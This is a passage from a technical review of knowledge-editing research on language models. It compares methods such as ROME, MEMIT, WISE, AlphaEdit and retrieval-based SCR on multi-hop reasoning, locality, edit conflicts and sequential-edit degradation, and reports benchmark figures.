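Zhao, He and colleagues at the University of Virginia (2026) have since confirmed, in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, that CaKE improves on earlier methods. After they edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, the model answered 62% of single-step questions correctly but only 13% of multi-hop ones. With CaKE, the figures were 77% and 41%. They object that CaKE trains on examples and leaves the model to form the right circuit by itself. Their method, MCircKE, first maps the circuit for a multi-hop question and then trains only that circuit.

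MCircKE beat CaKE by 15 points on GPT-2 Large but by only 3 on the larger GPT-J. MCircKE builds the chained question from facts supplied with the dataset, so a developer using it would apparently have to know in advance which further questions the edit should affect.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

CaKE covers only direct answers. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Yao and colleagues leave that case for later work. This is a large gap, because written steps might avoid much of the problem. Once the model has written that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, the country is in the text and finding its capital takes a single step.

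The ROME-edited Llama got 87% of single steps right. If it did as well on both steps of a two-step chain, and the errors were independent, it would answer roughly 75% of such questions correctly, far above the 18% it achieved on MQuAKE-CF without written steps. Yao and colleagues caution that intermediate steps can still be inconsistent.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the real picture is less favorable. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that handle images and text and write out a chain of reasoning, and reports that existing editing methods fail on them in ways the usual scores don't detect. A common test feeds the model the words of the target answer as it goes, so the model never produces its own reasoning, and accuracy comes out near 100%. *CRANE* proposes reading the whole chain, for instance to check whether the model used the right intermediate entity.

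*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) included reasoning models in a broader comparison, where a simple retrieval method beat every method that edits weights. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) pursues the direction that CaKE left open by training a model to write a chain of reasoning from the new fact and the question, then answer from that chain. Like IKE, this method needs the new fact supplied along with the question.

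### Facts that give way under pressure

Misleading context can change a model's answers even to questions it has always answered correctly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), with Yao as third author, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context. For example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to Jacob Palis after other agents agreed on that name.

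How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the test, though the abstract calls this interference mild. In the main experiments, with a single piece of interference, the same model's accuracy usually stayed between 65% and 90%.

The researchers propose that a fact is sturdier when the model also knows the facts around it. They score this as

*S* = *p*(target) × [*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ]^(1/*m*)

where *p*(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same rates for *m* related questions. Under simulated peer pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 18% for the best-connected third of facts and by 29% for the worst-connected third. Written reasoning did not reliably help. On Qwen2.5 it increased the fall for poorly connected facts from 26% to 32%, while asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced it to 23%.

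These tests exclude multi-hop questions and facts that change over time, so they bear on editing only indirectly. A training experiment in the same study is more directly relevant, because it taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had previously got wrong. After training on paraphrases, the model answered 92% of the questions correctly when asked directly but only 31% under pressure. Xu and colleagues then trained it to keep the same answer when related or irrelevant text surrounded the question. Accuracy under pressure rose to 61%, and direct accuracy was 93%.

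They warn that the same training could make a false belief harder to correct. This matters for knowledge editing because methods such as IKE work only if the prompt overrides what the model already believes.

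## What else does an edit change, and how many edits can a model take?

An edit can also change answers that it should have left alone. How often this happens depends on which other questions the tester asks. In the 2023 study, GPT-J kept over 99% of its unrelated answers on ZsRE after a ROME or MEMIT edit, but Yao and colleagues note that those questions came from a separate dataset, Natural Questions. CounterFact instead tests facts of the same kind as the edited one. T-Patcher edits preserved 96% of unrelated answers on ZsRE but only 8% on CounterFact.

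Yao and colleagues then ran three harder tests on GPT-J. They asked about other attributes of the edited subject, placed the edited statement before an unrelated question as a distraction, and gave the edited model commonsense reasoning tasks. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Method | Other attributes | Distracting sentence | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 12.9 | 9.5 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
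| SERAC | 99.5 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| T-Patcher | 91.5 | 17.6 | 75.0 |
| ROME | 78.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 86.8 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| IKE | 84.1 | 66.0 | 75.3 |

Most methods did poorly with the distracting sentence, but IKE's locality stayed relatively stable. IKE always puts the new fact in the prompt, so the test hardly differs from its normal use. SERAC, T-Patcher and IKE leave GPT-J's own weights alone, and their scores of about 75% on the other tasks give a rough baseline. ROME, MEND and FT-L, which rewrite weights, fell to around 50%, a large loss for methods meant to change one fact. MEMIT also rewrites weights but lost almost nothing.

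### Conflict and distortion

Two edits can each succeed and still leave a model inconsistent. Li, Zhang, Yao and three colleagues (2023) call this knowledge conflict in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. In their example, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After the second edit, the model should no longer output that Marie is married to Jacques.

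The researchers measured how far the second edit lowered the probability of the outdated fact. On GPT-J, that probability fell by 97% with fine-tuning, 61% with MEND and less than 0.1% with ROME, and it rose slightly with MEMIT. ROME and MEMIT use the subject as the key, so they attach the first edit to Marie and the second to Jacques, and neither edit overwrites the other.

Two edits can also damage a fact that connects them. Suppose one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and another changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The model should conclude that *Hamlet* is in German, but that conclusion depends on the fact that Shakespeare wrote the play. After pairs of edits like this, the probability of the connecting fact fell by 81% with ROME and 65% with MEMIT.

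Knowledge distortion is damage to other correct answers to the edited question. To test for it, Li and colleagues chose questions with several right answers, such as which awards a person has won. They replaced one right answer with a wrong one, then made a second edit to put the right answer back. If the question has *n* right answers, the ignore rate is

IR = (number of other right answers that became less probable) / (*n* − 1)

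A perfect reversal would give a rate of zero. On GPT-J, ROME's rate was 67% when the temporary answer resembled the correct answers and 79% when it did not. MEMIT's rates were 57% and 72%, respectively.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The ignore rate counts any fall in probability, however small. The second edit also pushes the model toward one answer. Since the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 1, making the model nearly certain of one award must lower the probabilities of the others. Some of the distortion may therefore be overconfidence, with the other facts still in the model.

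The researchers' remedy fits this reading. When they edited three right answers into the model together, MEMIT's ignore rate fell below 4%. But its success rate also fell, from nearly 100% to 94% in the easier setting and 80% in the harder one. A developer would also need to know the other right answers beforehand.

*ConceptEdit* (2024), a benchmark from the Zhejiang group, tests edits to the definitions of concepts rather than to facts. Existing methods could change a definition to some extent, but doing so could distort the model's knowledge about instances of the concept. For example, editing the definition of "fruit" might change the model's answers about apples.

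In the 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues compare editing a language model with editing a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. If someone changes a link and then changes it back, the graph is exactly as it was. A language model spreads its knowledge over many shared parameters, so a second edit that restores the old answer still leaves the model changed. According to the survey, T-Patcher and IKE edits are easy to reverse because a user can detach what these methods add. To undo a ROME edit, a developer could go back to a saved copy of the weights, but would also lose every later edit.

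In slides for the Pitfalls paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, Li and colleagues conceded that researchers did not yet fully understand how knowledge is structured in these models.

### From one edit to a thousand

Standard tests don't measure the effect of repeated editing because researchers undo each edit before making the next. A developer who corrects a model over several months would want to keep all the edits. When Yao and colleagues kept every edit in a 2023 test, MEND's scores had dropped sharply by the tenth. ROME held up for 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEMIT also declined past 100, though less steeply. SERAC and T-Patcher were generally stable.

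MEMIT can also make many edits at once, which is easier than making them in sequence. In the same study, it wrote 1,000 facts simultaneously with little loss of reliability or generalization, although locality fell. A simultaneous edit accounts for all 1,000 facts in one calculation. In sequential editing, MEMIT calculates each change without accounting for the facts it wrote earlier, so a new edit can disturb an old one. It therefore means little to say that a method "handles 1,000 edits" without specifying whether they were simultaneous or sequential.

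The 2024 survey tested small and large numbers of sequential edits. Five edits to Llama-2-7B-chat barely changed its scores on six general benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the model scored 45.4% before editing and 45.2% after editing with ROME. The one clear exception was FT-L, which lowered the score to 34.6%.

MMLU, one of the six benchmarks, could not have shown much damage because the unedited model scored only 6.9% on it. The benchmark tests general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Something was probably wrong with how the model's answers were extracted from its output.

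Yao and his colleagues then mixed edits from three datasets and applied up to 1,000. By 1,000 edits, scores for all three methods (FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA) had dropped steeply on every measure, though AdaLoRA's were fairly stable for about the first 100. The survey suggests this happens because methods edit the same area of the model for every fact (ROME always edits the fifth layer) and base their calculations on the original model, which matches the edited model less closely after each edit.

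### Why the damage builds up

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, give a more exact account. They write the weight change from one edit as Δ = *αβ*ᵀ. When the layer receives an input *k*, the edit adds

Δ*k* = (*β*ᵀ*k*)*α*

The number *β*ᵀ*k* measures how strongly the input activates the edit, and *α* is what the edit then adds to the output. Ideally *β*ᵀ*k* would be zero for every question except the ones the edit concerns. In practice it is only small. After *T* edits, the layer adds all of them together:

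(*β*₁ᵀ*k*)*α*₁ + (*β*₂ᵀ*k*)*α*₂ + … + (*β*ₜᵀ*k*)*α*ₜ

Suppose a developer has edited what a model stores about the native languages of thousands of people. A question about one person strongly activates the right edit and weakly activates many others, some of which favor Russian or Dutch. Together, these weak effects can outweigh the right answer. The interference grows when unrelated questions activate old edits, and when the *α* vectors of different edits overlap.

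AlphaEdit reduces the unwanted activation, which helps explain why it outlasts MEMIT. Cao and colleagues' method, DeltaEdit, also reduces the overlap. When interference from earlier edits passes a threshold, DeltaEdit makes the new *α* nearly perpendicular to the old ones. After 3,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, the model's top answer was the edited one in 94% of cases with DeltaEdit, 77% with AlphaEdit, and 0% with ROME and MEMIT. This is good evidence for the explanation, since reducing the suspected cause improved the result. On ZsRE, however, DeltaEdit and AlphaEdit were almost level, and the researchers think this is because ZsRE's answers resemble each other less.

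In the same experiment, the score depended heavily on the measure. A common alternative counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. MEMIT scored 50% by that standard, about what chance would give, even though the model's top answer was never the edited one.

### Keeping edits apart

WISE, the method that stores edits in a copy of one layer's weights, tries to avoid this build-up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, list Yao as the fifth of nine authors. For each question, the model compares what the edited and original weights would produce:

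*d*(*x*) = ‖*A*(*x*)(*W*′ − *W*)‖

*A*(*x*) is the layer's activation for question *x*, *W* is the original matrix and *W*′ is the edited copy. Training makes *d* large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones. The model uses the copy only if *d* exceeds the smallest value recorded for any edit. To keep edits in the copy from interfering with each other, WISE divides them into groups, trains each group on a different random subset of the weights, and merges the results.

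Wang and colleagues tested up to 1,000 sequential edits on LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE. The table gives the percentage scores after the last edit. FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty for changing important weights.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| FT-EWC | 76 | 69 | 8 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

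With GRACE, the model answered the exact questions correctly but almost none of their rewordings. WISE had the best balance, but its reliability was also lower than the 98% it had reached after a single edit.

Newer papers report many more sequential edits, with more than 10,000 in *LyapLock* (2025) and up to a million in *UltraEdit* (2025). They mainly test the edited questions, rewordings of them, and unrelated questions. Good scores on these tests show that a model can hold many separate answers, which is progress on the collapse Yao found, but they are weaker evidence that it can reason from those answers.

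### The case for supplying the fact instead

The strongest challenge to weight editing comes from researchers outside Yao's group. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scores are inflated by teacher forcing, which means feeding a model the target answer as it goes. They count both WISE and the 2024 survey among the studies that used teacher forcing, although the survey itself describes ordinary generation.

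They retested 12 methods by letting each model write its own answer and having a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge whether it matched the target. They made all the edits in each dataset one after another. They compared these methods with their own retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which keeps new facts as plain text. For each question, a search program finds the most similar facts, and the model either picks the relevant one, which is then added to the prompt, or replies that none applies.

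The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, in percent.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 4.7 | 52.4 |
| ICE | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.9 | 53.8 |
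| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The unedited model scores only 14.3% on locality, so the judge was evidently comparing answers with reference answers rather than with the model's earlier ones. AlphaEdit's 8.4% is about two fifths lower. IKE and ICE had an advantage because the researchers gave them the right fact, so they didn't have to search for it. SCR is the fairer comparison, and it beat AlphaEdit on all four measures, most clearly on questions that depend on the new fact.

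WISE did much worse here than in its own paper. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, its reliability was 8%, compared with 77% in the earlier test. The models and datasets differ somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that the scoring matters a lot. AlphaEdit also did much worse on rewordings, scoring 55.5% here compared with 91% in another sequential test on a Llama-3 model.

Retrieval had side effects too. On the dataset of false answers about popular subjects, SCR lowered Llama-2's locality from 29.7% to 11.6%. It also slows each answer, because the model must search and then read a longer prompt, while a weight edit adds no delay once made.

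Yao and his colleagues also edited a reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. Its written reasoning sometimes led it away from the edited answer. In one case, an edit had changed the father of the mythical Eteocles to Dagobert. When asked who the father was, the model began with "Dagobert," expressed doubt, and settled on Clovis I. On mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits, and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it still averaged 53.1% after 100 edits.

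In their 2026 paper, Ren and colleagues add a theory of why small weight changes can do wide damage. A model's internal states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the effect of an edit along direction *k* as

*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / *σ*ₖ

where *c*ₖ is the change that the edit causes, and *σ*ₖ/√*n* is the typical size of the signal in that direction across *n* sample inputs. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest *σ* is over 100 million times the smallest. A change that would be negligible in a strong direction can therefore overwhelm the signal in a weak one.

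The theory doesn't show that the weak directions matter for the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they do, so they looked for a correlation between *R* and reliability. As edits accumulated, larger values of *R* went with lower reliability for ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but they found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit. They call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and say their results are no reason to reject weight editing altogether.

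Their paper is not an independent confirmation, because its five authors include all four from the 2025 study and it repeats some of the same figures. It does add tests on models of 13 and 14 billion parameters. The abstract's claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities does not fit AlphaEdit's mathematics scores. The case against using ROME and MEND for repeated correction is very strong. The main evidence against AlphaEdit is its poor portability and locality.

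### Does context solve the problem?

SCR filters out the irrelevant material that Yao objected to in retrieval well enough to beat every weight-editing method on average. But its memory held short statements, each written to express one fact. The experiments do not test a search through thousands of long documents, where a company would face much more of the noise Yao describes. Yao and his colleagues recommend putting updates in context mainly when there are few of them, and suggest that retraining may be more reliable when there are many.

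A model can still answer wrongly when the prompt contains a relevant update. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, which Yao co-wrote for EMNLP 2026, reports that models often mishandle updates they receive in context. This weakens the case for replacing weight editing entirely with context, but weight editing still did worse in the direct comparison.

Some of Yao's recent work, such as *WorldMind* (2026), a co-written project on AI agents, stores changing knowledge outside the model's weights. This suits agents because their knowledge of their surroundings may change from one step to the next. It does not mean that Yao has given up on editing for facts that change less often.
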